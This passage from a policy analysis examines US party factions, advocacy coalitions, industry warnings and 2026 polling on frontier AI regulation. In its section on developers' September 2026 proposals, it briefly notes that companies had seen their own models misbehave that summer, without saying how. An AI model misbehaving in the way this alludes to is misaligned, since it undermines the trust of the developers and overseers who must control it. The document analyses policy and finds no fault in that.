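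Other social conservatives think the companies themselves are the danger. Toscano and Stone (2026) argue in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* that chatbots threaten children and families, and that liability for AI companies is popular with both parties' voters. They wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against preemption, so they are not neutral. But their account of the party's divisions fits the record in Congress. By January 2026, Republican leaders had twice failed to add preemption to bills that Congress had to pass, the first time after a 99–1 Senate vote against it.

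Populists object on behalf of workers. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has said that AI is "against the working man", and he introduced a bill to make AI developers and operators liable for harm. Other Republicans mainly want to protect the power of the states, which has already brought them into conflict with their own president. Miller and Morris report in *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan after the November 2026 elections, that the White House spent the previous year obstructing AI safety bills in Republican-led states.

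Supporters of preemption sometimes disagree among themselves. In June 2026 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he would look to the House commerce committee for an AI bill rather than to a bipartisan draft by Jay Obernolte, a fellow Republican who also wanted to displace state laws.

Republicans' heavy losses in November made the argument more public. Miller and Morris quote the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, who wants the party to distance itself from Elon Musk, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former top AI adviser. Amy Kremer, an activist in Trump's movement, said Republicans had gambled on AI money and ignored their voters. Republicans in Congress are under pressure to join Democrats on stricter rules before the 2028 elections.

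That pressure may not last, because AI is only a small part of the party's post-election argument. In the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's grip on his party is in question* (2026), prominent Republicans mostly argue about Trump and whether to return to traditional conservatism. Republicans who blame Trump or his family's business dealings for the defeat can change course without changing their position on AI. Trump has not changed his position on AI and recently wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's term for AI.

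It can also be hard to tell which faction a group belongs to. Miller and Morris describe Janet Kelly, who leads Alliance for a Better Future, as a conservative who favours AI regulation. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a Higher Ground Institute guide, lists the same group as an ally of the pro-industry "Tech Right". Both descriptions could be partly right, since a group can support some AI rules and still prefer the light national standard that industry wants.

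### Democrats and the choice of remedy

Democrats are more united on the need for binding rules, but they disagree about which rules to make and how much to give up for them. In June 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill with Obernolte that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft the same day because it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". The country's largest union federation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation all opposed the draft's preemption of state law.

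That same month Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed that the government take half of every major AI company. His proposal was far more radical than Trahan's draft, but Trump said he planned to discuss government stakes with the companies. People on the left and right who distrust large companies can agree on a sweeping idea even when a careful compromise attracts little support from either party.

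Since the election, Democrats have proposed remedies that differ greatly in strictness. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that Greg Casar, who chairs the House's progressive caucus, agreed with her. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reports that Sanders also wants a ban on superintelligence. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed prefers an independent agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration.

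Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate's commerce committee, has proposed independent pre-release audits based on enforceable federal standards. Trahan's newer draft would hold developers liable when their systems do something that would be unlawful for a person. Unlike her June draft, it would leave state laws in place. Other Democrats have suggested federal charters for AI companies, like those for banks.

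A pause would stop a developer from building a more advanced model, whereas an audit might only delay a release. Liability would let the developer release the model and pay later if it caused harm. Democrats who agree that AI is dangerous may therefore still vote against each other's bills.

Some of them also disagree about what the problem is. Gage distinguishes an "AI Safety" faction, which fears catastrophe from advanced AI, from "AI Populists", who think the main problem is who controls the technology. The safety faction wants both parties to take up the issue, while the populists want Democrats to become known as the party that stands up to the AI industry. If the populists succeed, Republicans will have less to gain from supporting strict rules.

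AI rules had not yet become a party dividing line in September 2026. Winsor (2026) wrote in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* that neither party had claimed the issue and that Democratic leaders seemed reluctant to take it up. The election may have changed that. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, describe Democrats who won after campaigning against technology companies and data centres, some of whom now see their victories as a mandate to act. But opposing data centres doesn't commit a politician to any particular rule for frontier models.

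### When a divided party helps strict rules

A split within a party usually protects existing law because it makes a majority harder to form. Republican divisions over preemption have so far helped keep state frontier laws in force. Similar divisions among Democrats could prevent Congress from creating a federal licence.

A party split helps a strict new rule pass when the rule's supporters are united and some of its usual opponents also want it, even if for different reasons. For example, a Republican worried about children and a Democrat worried about catastrophe could both vote to make AI companies liable for harm. The 2022 Colorado law passed in much this way, with Democrats in control and Republicans divided.

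The choice of tool matters in the next Senate because Democrats' 56 seats leave them four votes short of ending a filibuster. Suppose a liability bill keeps 54 Democrats and attracts eight Republicans. It has 62 votes and can go forward. If a licensing bill keeps only 46 Democrats and attracts three Republicans, it has 49 votes and fails. These vote counts are invented, but Hawley's bill suggests that the parties are more likely to agree on liability, and the state survey suggests that a powerful new agency would be much harder to agree on.

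Dissenting Republicans will also have more chances to vote for AI rules from January, when Democratic leaders can bring forward bills that appeal to a few of them. While Republicans ran both chambers, their leaders could keep bills they disliked from reaching a vote. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats might get some help from sceptical Republicans, but also that Trump resists anything that could hinder the industry. Defying him would hurt Republicans politically. Sanders still thinks Trump could be persuaded, because "he changes his mind every day".

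Members who want the strictest rules can also cause a stalemate if they reject anything milder. Whether that makes AI rules weaker depends on what the milder bill would replace. If Congress considered a modest audit requirement that left state laws alone, voting it down in the hope of a licensing requirement could leave the country with no federal audits. Trahan's June draft, by contrast, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Democrats who opposed it could reasonably think that passing no federal law would leave stricter rules in place than passing the draft.

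## Coalitions and their claims about AI dangers

The groups that opposed Representative Trahan's June draft usually work on different problems. Unions worry mainly about jobs, civil liberties groups about surveillance and discrimination, and AI safety groups about catastrophe. They came together because none of them wanted Congress to suspend state laws.

An advocacy coalition is a set of people and organisations who share core beliefs about a policy and coordinate over years. Its members can include legislators, agency staff, researchers and journalists as well as campaigners. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed a theory of these coalitions, the advocacy coalition framework, in the 1980s. Sabatier and Weible's *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* presents the theory as a way to study "wicked" problems, in which people disagree about goals as well as technical facts.

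### Three layers of belief

The framework sorts beliefs by how widely they apply. Deep core beliefs concern people and society in general, such as how far to trust markets or the state. Policy core beliefs concern one area of policy. *Understanding the Dynamics of More Restrictive Medicines Policy*, a study of Australia's tighter rules on codeine, describes these beliefs as views on how important a problem is, what causes it and what would solve it. Secondary beliefs concern particular tools and details.

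A person's deep core belief might be that companies should not impose large risks on the public without its consent. Her policy core belief might be that frontier developers will not control those risks voluntarily. A preference for a yearly audit over a licence would be a secondary belief, which she could change without leaving the coalition.

The deeper beliefs are harder to change because people use them to filter new information. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) explain that people do this because nobody can process everything relevant to a policy. People also tend to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are, which is known as the "devil shift".

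Each side of the AI debate portrays the other as a powerful lobby. The National Interest's *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership* repeats a report that a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers "took over Washington". Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* describes Meta's thirty lobbyists as a small army. Lobbying figures favour the second complaint. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that industry organisations had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, but a count of lobbyists doesn't measure how many officials they persuaded.

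Coalitions do learn, but mostly about tactics. *Using the Advocacy Coalition Framework to understand EU pharmaceutical policy* describes drug companies that wanted the European Union to let them advertise prescription medicines to the public. American deregulation helped them somewhat but did not overcome Europe's commitment to consumer protection. They then asked only for an exception for information about a few conditions, such as asthma and diabetes, and lost again. On this account, major change requires an outside event, such as a health crisis or a new government. The July attack on Hugging Face may have been such an event for AI, since OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 only afterwards.

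The framework also assumes that coalitions form around shared beliefs more than overlapping interests, as David Blair notes in a paper on Canadian climate policy listed by IPPA, an association of policy researchers. This matters for AI because a company that warns about its own product might be acting on its beliefs or its interests.

### Who fears what

| Coalition | Main fears | Rules it tends to want |
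|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk groups | Loss of human control, or a model that helps someone kill many people | Tests before release, audits, licences, sometimes a pause |
| Civil rights and labour groups | Discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs | Duties on employers, police and others who use AI |
| Child-safety groups | Chatbots that manipulate or harm children | Limits on products for minors, and liability for companies |
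| National-security advocates | A lead for China, theft of models, or their use in attacks | Chip export controls, security duties, government testing |
| Light-touch industry and libertarian groups | Lost innovation, and rules that protect large firms | Existing law, voluntary standards or a mild national rule |

These categories are rough, and an organisation can belong to more than one. Organisations can also support the same rule for different reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement" and recommends it to people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about its distant ones. Its examples include limits on military AI, on which activists and lawyers from both camps had already worked together for years. In frontier regulation, both camps could probably agree on stronger whistleblower protection, because it could help employees report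 either biased or dangerous products.

An alliance that rests only on a secondary belief can break when somebody offers one member a separate deal. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the plan failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew her support. She said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal ones such as her Kids Online Safety Act (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, 2025). A child-safety group that took the same view might accept preemption in return for a children's law, and catastrophic-risk groups would then lose state laws on frontier AI.

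National-security advocates can support or oppose stricter AI regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country can make itself safe by removing safeguards and winning the AI race. He argues that the security threats from AI instead call for stronger regulation. The Trump administration has acted on both ideas. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that administration officials pressed Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills while the administration was discussing government review of powerful models before release.

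The light-touch coalition is also divided over lawsuits. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that lawmakers seldom need new statutes for new technology because courts can already order compensation for harm. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes protecting developers from some of those lawsuits if they accept private oversight. Both oppose a powerful new agency, but they would probably disagree about a liability bill.

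### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other harms?

Many civil rights advocates object to talk of extinction because they think it distracts people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether it does in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential threats. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated what AI might do.

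The existential items raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such fall in the third experiment, where participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

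This is fairly good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, which are limited more by time than by lack of concern. A committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the year to bioweapons has none left for hiring software, even if all its members care about discrimination. The experiments also measured reactions to a handful of items in 2024, and years of coverage could have a larger effect.

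### Warnings as information

The simplest explanation for a warning is that the speaker believes AI poses a danger and wants lawmakers to act on it. Such a warning can lead to a better law if the danger is real, the speaker knows something lawmakers don't, and lawmakers can tell a sound claim from a bad one.

In May 2023 more than 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers, some with direct knowledge of the most advanced systems, signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Brave (in a) new world*, an article about medical chatbots, recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate panel two weeks earlier that government intervention would be critical.

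The journal *Nature* responded in an editorial that called such warnings "fearmongering" and asked for discussion of actual risks. *Big bang, low bar* disputes that editorial. An unlikely danger can still justify a rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would cost $5 trillion and a $10 billion rule would cut its probability from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving would be $25 billion, more than the rule costs. If the rule cut the probability only to 0.9%, the expected saving would be $5 billion, less than the rule costs. Besides the size of the danger, lawmakers need to know how much a particular rule would reduce it, which a warning alone leaves out.

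Companies are often in the best position to supply that evidence, but they don't always do so. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on AI sent to federal agencies. After adjusting for comment length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. This measures only the quantity of citations, which can be irrelevant or misleading, and it leaves out what companies tell officials in private. Still, the finding gives lawmakers a reason to ask for test results when a developer says its technology is dangerous.

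A sceptic would add that building a model does not make someone good at predicting disasters. The people who know most about frontier models also tend to own shares in the companies that make them, or to have built careers on the importance of AI. Lawmakers can reduce the influence of these interests by giving independent evaluators access to the models.

### Warnings as a cascade

People can also come to believe a claim simply because they keep hearing it, a process Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge a risk partly by how easily examples come to mind, so each repetition makes the risk seem more likely and gives others a reason to repeat it. Some people take their neighbours' concern as evidence, while others keep their doubts to themselves because they don't want to seem callous. Activists or companies may start the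 process deliberately.

The error comes from counting one piece of evidence several times. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a warning is twice as likely if the danger is real. Three independent warnings should raise her estimate to 47%. If all three repeat the same report, she has only one warning, and her estimate should rise to only 18%. A politician who cannot trace the claims to their source may therefore support a much stricter rule than the evidence justifies.

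Dickinson thinks new technologies have repeatedly provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, with examples from the printing press to lifts and ChatGPT. He draws on the sociologist Stanley Cohen's theory of moral panic and argues that the resulting laws often protect established companies and discourage experiments.

But his examples cannot show how often early fear is mistaken. Fear of smog also spread quickly in the 1960s, and smog was a real danger. Cascades can spread true beliefs as well as false ones. The theory applies just as well to claims that favour weak rules. Politicians who hear from many people that regulation will let China win may be counting the same argument many times.

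Concern that rises with new evidence and falls when a feared event fails to happen would count against a cascade. The July attack provided some new evidence, but it did not show that AI agents could cause a catastrophe. A cascade could begin if people repeatedly cited the attack as proof that they could.

### Warnings that serve a company

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the third account its name in a 1983 article, "Bootleggers and Baptists". In parts of the American South, Baptists supported, on moral grounds, laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality.

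The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act are a well-known case. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (Ackerman and Hassler, 1981) describes how they pushed new coal power plants to install costly scrubbers even when the plants burned cleaner coal from the West. Environmentalists got a strict rule, and eastern producers of dirtier coal kept their customers. The rule was stricter than necessary for some plants because those producers' interests had shaped its details.

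For an AI company to use regulation against its rivals, a rule must hurt them more than it hurts the company, and the company must have some influence over the rule's wording. The market makes the first condition plausible. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, point out that training a frontier model is expensive while running it is comparatively cheap, which favours a few large producers. They warn that those producers might lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

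If compliance costs every covered developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $600 million spends 3.3%. But the smallest rivals fall below the revenue threshold in the state frontier laws and avoid most of the cost, so the leaders have little to gain from those laws in the way Yandle described. They might gain more from a licence that took a new competitor years to obtain.

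In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts in government, research and civil society. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One of those three said regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Another said developers weren't seeking such barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful, a reason that no longer holds. Ball, who opposes a central regulator, also writes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

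### Capture can make rules weaker or stricter

Wei and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry brought it about by influencing policymakers. By this definition, it isn't capture when a company persuades a legislator to fix a badly worded clause, or when a regulator chooses a bad policy without industry's help. Most of the people they interviewed did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many were concerned about how much influence the companies had.

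The most common channel, mentioned in 15 of the 17 interviews, was agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Experts also said that large companies sometimes support rules that match what they already do. Complying with such rules would cost them little, and SB 53's requirement to publish safety plans fits the description fairly well.

A resemblance of this kind does not prove capture. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule may suit a group that did not cause it. The same caution applies to *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues. They looked for signs of corporate capture in news coverage of large AI events and identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports can show that companies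 used a tactic, but they seldom show that a law would have been stricter without it.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how safety language can weaken a law. Developers present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will add that safeguard", but say the science of testing is too new when a legislature proposes binding rules. In 2024, Anthropic called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" when it commented on SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom later vetoed. OpenAI had called the science "nascent" in comments to the government in 2023.

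Both claims can be true. A test might be good enough for a company to delay its own product but too unreliable for a state to base fines on. Yew and Judge accept that safety techniques may work as intended, and they do not claim to know the companies' motives. Their argument is uncomfortable for developers because research can always continue, so the science may never seem mature enough for a binding rule. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues more bluntly that large parts of the industry helped shape federal AI oversight and then fought even SB 1047's narrow requirements.

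Ball worries about influence from a wider range of groups. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, all of which have powerful lobbies. If one agency controlled frontier models, each of these groups could press it to slow AI down or make it less useful, for example by requiring a licensed professional to check a model's work. Such rules would be stricter without making anyone safer. He thinks elected legislatures should settle these conflicts openly. He also doubts that Congress would fund the agency properly, since it has underfunded the bureau that enforces chip export controls despite support from both parties.

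Ball proposes instead that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Competition between these bodies might produce better tests than a single agency would, but it might also reward the body that is easiest to satisfy, a danger Ball acknowledges and tries to guard against. Yew and Judge see a similar risk in the companies' work with outside evaluators, whom they compare to the credit-rating agencies that banks paid to rate their own bonds.

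### What developers asked for in September 2026

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step alone. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, and Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, posted "Dario is right".

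The timing fits the first account, because these companies had seen their own models misbehave that summer and knew more about it than the public did. But an essay gives lawmakers only a judgement. Of Amodei's proposals, putting evaluators inside the companies would do most to help outsiders check the warning, because the evaluators could give lawmakers evidence.

When three chief executives endorse the same essay within days, their endorsements are not independent evidence. The theory of cascades therefore gives a reason to put less weight on their agreement, but not to ignore it, because each of them has access to his own company's tests. The senator in the earlier example would learn more from comparing those tests than from counting the endorsements.

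Self-interest could explain the proposal for industry coordination. In most markets, rivals who agreed to slow down together would attract scrutiny from competition authorities, and a slower pace would help the leading company stay ahead. On 15 September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. That position would suit a company hoping to catch up, but he may also have sincerely thought the danger was smaller. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for Musk's support if his company was behind, though he gave up nothing by writing a short post.

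Anthropic's earlier conduct is just as hard to interpret. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Critics can say that the company dropped its promise when keeping it became bad for business. Defenders can say that if one company paused, a less careful rival would just take the lead, which is a good argument for a law that binds all of them.

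Choices in which safety conflicts with profit would provide better evidence. A general call for regulation is the kind of cheap talk that McNollgast warned about. Support for a specific bill with expensive audits and large fines would be stronger evidence, especially if the company kept supporting the bill after it became likely to pass. Private lobbying would reveal even more. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that favour AI rules in public are much less supportive in private, and trade associations can oppose a bill that their members praise. A company's election spending may also contradict its public position.

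A developer's response to amendments could be a sharper test of its motives. Suppose a developer supports a national audit requirement that would also preempt state laws, and a senator proposes letting states set stricter rules. If the developer still supports the bill, it probably values the audits. If it withdraws its support, it probably wanted the bill in large part for the preemption, though it might also reasonably object to following many different sets of rules.

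Internal documents would also help show whether the companies' warnings are sincere. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could bring some to light if a judge orders the company to hand them over. If employees were as worried in private messages as their executives were in public, the warnings would look sincere. But knowing whether the warnings were sincere wouldn't establish whether they were right, because people can honestly overestimate a danger and a cynical company can describe a real one accurately.

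## Public fear of AI and when it affects votes

Many voters think AI is dangerous, but party competition will make frontier AI rules stricter only if that fear changes how people vote. A voter can believe that AI might end in disaster without wanting new rules, want new rules but care more about food prices, or call AI a vital issue and still vote for their usual party. Politicians and campaigners often cite a poll about one of these attitudes as though it measured another.

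### From fear to votes

The best recent measure of public fear of AI is a Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 5 October 2026. Of the 3,526 registered voters surveyed, 62% thought AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

The clearest source on regulation is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). Between 17 February and 20 March, the center asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. Of these, 65% said too little, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said too little, as did 43% of those who expected AI to be very good for the country.

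It is harder to say how much AI matters to voters, because the answer depends heavily on how the question is asked. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports how many registered voters called each of 16 issues very important to their vote. AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults what the next Congress's highest priorities should be, in a poll described in KSAT's *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (2026). For *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, had people choose five issues for the president and Congress to focus on. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll on the single most important issue.

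The most quoted figures on votes come from NBC's exit poll, which asked people how much AI and data centres had mattered in their vote for Congress. 23% answered "crucial" and 33% "major" (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

| Poll, autumn 2026 | What people had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll (Nazzaro and Frazin) | Say how much AI and data centres mattered in their vote | 56% crucial or major |
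| Pew Research Center | Rate AI's importance to their vote | 44% very important |
| AP-NORC (KSAT) | Rate new AI laws as a priority for Congress | About 40% high priority |
| Navigator Research | Choose five priorities from a list | 21% |
| New York Times/Siena (Cato Institute) | Name the most important issue in their vote | Under 1% for AI and data centres |

All five results can be true at once, because a voter who rates issues one at a time can call every one of them very important, while a voter who must choose has to leave something out. In Pew's poll, AI's 44% ranked only 11th of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84%. Gallup's results are similar. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) puts the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran at the top of the list, and the Cato Institute notes that AI and data centres came 10th of 11 issues. UA.News' *Gallup names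 top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that climate change came last, with 29% of Gallup's 1,057 registered voters calling it extremely important.

Exit pollsters also asked voters for their top concern, but apparently did not offer AI as an answer. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives early CNN figures that total 100% across six concerns, led by the economy at 39% and democracy at 32%.

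In the politicians' dilemma, *e* is the votes a party gains by being stricter than its rival, and none of these numbers measures it. Imagine 1,000 voters in a close race, of whom 560 call AI a crucial or major factor. Suppose 530 of those would have voted the same way without it, because of prices or their opinion of Trump. If the candidate with stricter AI rules takes 20 of the other 30 from a rival and loses nobody, the margin between them moves by 4 percentage points, enough to decide many races. If all 560 would have voted the same way anyway, the margin doesn't move, but an exit poll would show the same 56% as in the first case.

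### Did voters ask for frontier rules?

The exit-poll question combined AI and data centres, so voters angry about their electricity bills and voters afraid of a rogue model could both answer "crucial". Nazzaro and Frazin describe the 56% as a result about data centres, while Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites it as evidence that concerns about AI played a seminal role in the elections.

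Most people who oppose data centres give local reasons. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed building data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. In *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), the top concerns were energy use and higher bills (44%) and scarce water (38%).

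Still, voters' views of data centres are connected to their views of AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. He also runs the Alliance for Secure AI, so this interpretation suits his cause. Opposition to a local data centre could also lead people to dislike AI.

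Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, more than half of them in Ohio, though other trackers' counts differ slightly. The measures included bans, temporary halts, limits on energy use and advisory votes. Voters chose restrictions in every case except Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra review of industrial projects. Such measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the 40 wins probably exaggerate the strength of feeling elsewhere. But in the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community.

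These limits are not rules on frontier AI, but if enough places adopted them, they could slow the training of frontier models by restricting computing power. However, a company can build somewhere else.

Data centres produced something close to the bidding war that the politicians' dilemma predicts. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew in 2026, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some permits, and Texas shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott lost the election. Voters could see what each candidate was offering on data centres, but there has been no comparable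 electoral contest over rules for frontier models.

Polls that don't ask about data centres are slightly more informative about frontier rules. When Navigator Research asked people in October for their two main worries about AI, 44% chose safety and security, ahead of the economy and society at 35% each. But that answer covered scams and cyberattacks as well as dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. Asked to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, nearly half chose independent experts outside government and industry, and a third chose a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration. This looks more encouraging for audits than for licensing, although people can trust experts without wanting a law that requires audits.

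There is good evidence that voters wanted more AI regulation and that many voted with data centres in mind, but little evidence that they voted for any particular duty on frontier developers. Politicians might still respond as if they had, because a new member of Congress has to interpret the same vague numbers.

### Which came first, the party or the issue?

People who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor tended to vote for Democrats, according to the Cato Institute's account of several state exit polls. Democrats may have won these voters by opposing the industry, or people already voting for Democrats may have adopted an issue their candidates kept talking about.

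Pew's figures fit the second explanation fairly well. AI was very important to 54% of voters who preferred Democratic candidates and 34% of those who preferred Republicans. But Democratic voters also rated 11 of the other 15 issues higher than Republican voters did, including healthcare, education and foreign policy. Part of the gap on AI may therefore come from stronger feelings among voters whose party was out of power.

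Researchers used the August survey to try to separate the two explanations. Among opponents of data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. That is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a third factor could explain both answers. Trump publicly championed data centres, so people who had turned against him had a reason to dislike both data centres and his party's candidates.

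Opposition to Trump alone could account for much of the result. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that roughly 4 in 10 of about 80,000 voters surveyed said they were voting to express opposition to him. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll also opposed a data centre in their area, but this did not stop them from voting overwhelmingly Republican.

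The state figures are a further reason for caution. Ohio voters were about as likely as voters nationally to call the subject crucial or major, even though Ohio had 21 of the ballot measures and a Senate race in which data centres were a central issue. The share was 55% in Ohio, 57% in Texas, 53% in Mississippi and 56% nationally. Perhaps the national news had already reached everyone, or perhaps the question mostly measured a general dislike of AI that a local campaign could not increase much. Interviewing the same people before and after the parties took their positions would be a better way to find out.

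### Do the parties' voters fear the same things?

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues studied beliefs about AI's economic effects among about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. They asked about prices, product quality and jobs, including whether AI would help workers or replace them (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who answer many questions in similar ways, and identified four sets of beliefs.

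People who thought AI would help workers and give consumers lower prices and better products preferred to help people adapt through education and retraining. Those who expected companies to use it to replace workers and save money preferred policies that would delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans. These beliefs lined up with people's existing party preferences, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit the division.

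That seems to conflict with an earlier poll. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2025, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict government regulation of AI. Party made no significant difference once other characteristics, including ideology, were accounted for. But the two studies asked about different things. People can agree on regulation in general and disagree about particulars, as the local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 did. Here the particulars are whether AI will destroy jobs and what the government should do for the people who lose them. Borwein and her co-authors asked about the economy, so their results do not show a party division over catastrophic risk.

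Voters do not yet clearly favor one party on AI. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party to handle it, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to do so. This supports one premise of the politicians' dilemma, that neither party owns the issue, but it also suggests that many voters may not believe either party's promises.

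Democrats and Republicans are deeply divided over who would handle AI regulation better, though less than on some other issues. An Annenberg poll asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better. Annenberg presents AI as unusually free of party conflict, and AI regulation did have the highest share of respondents who said "about the same", at 24%. The 65-point gap between the parties was also smaller than the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy, which were 75 points or more.

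### What would voters give up?

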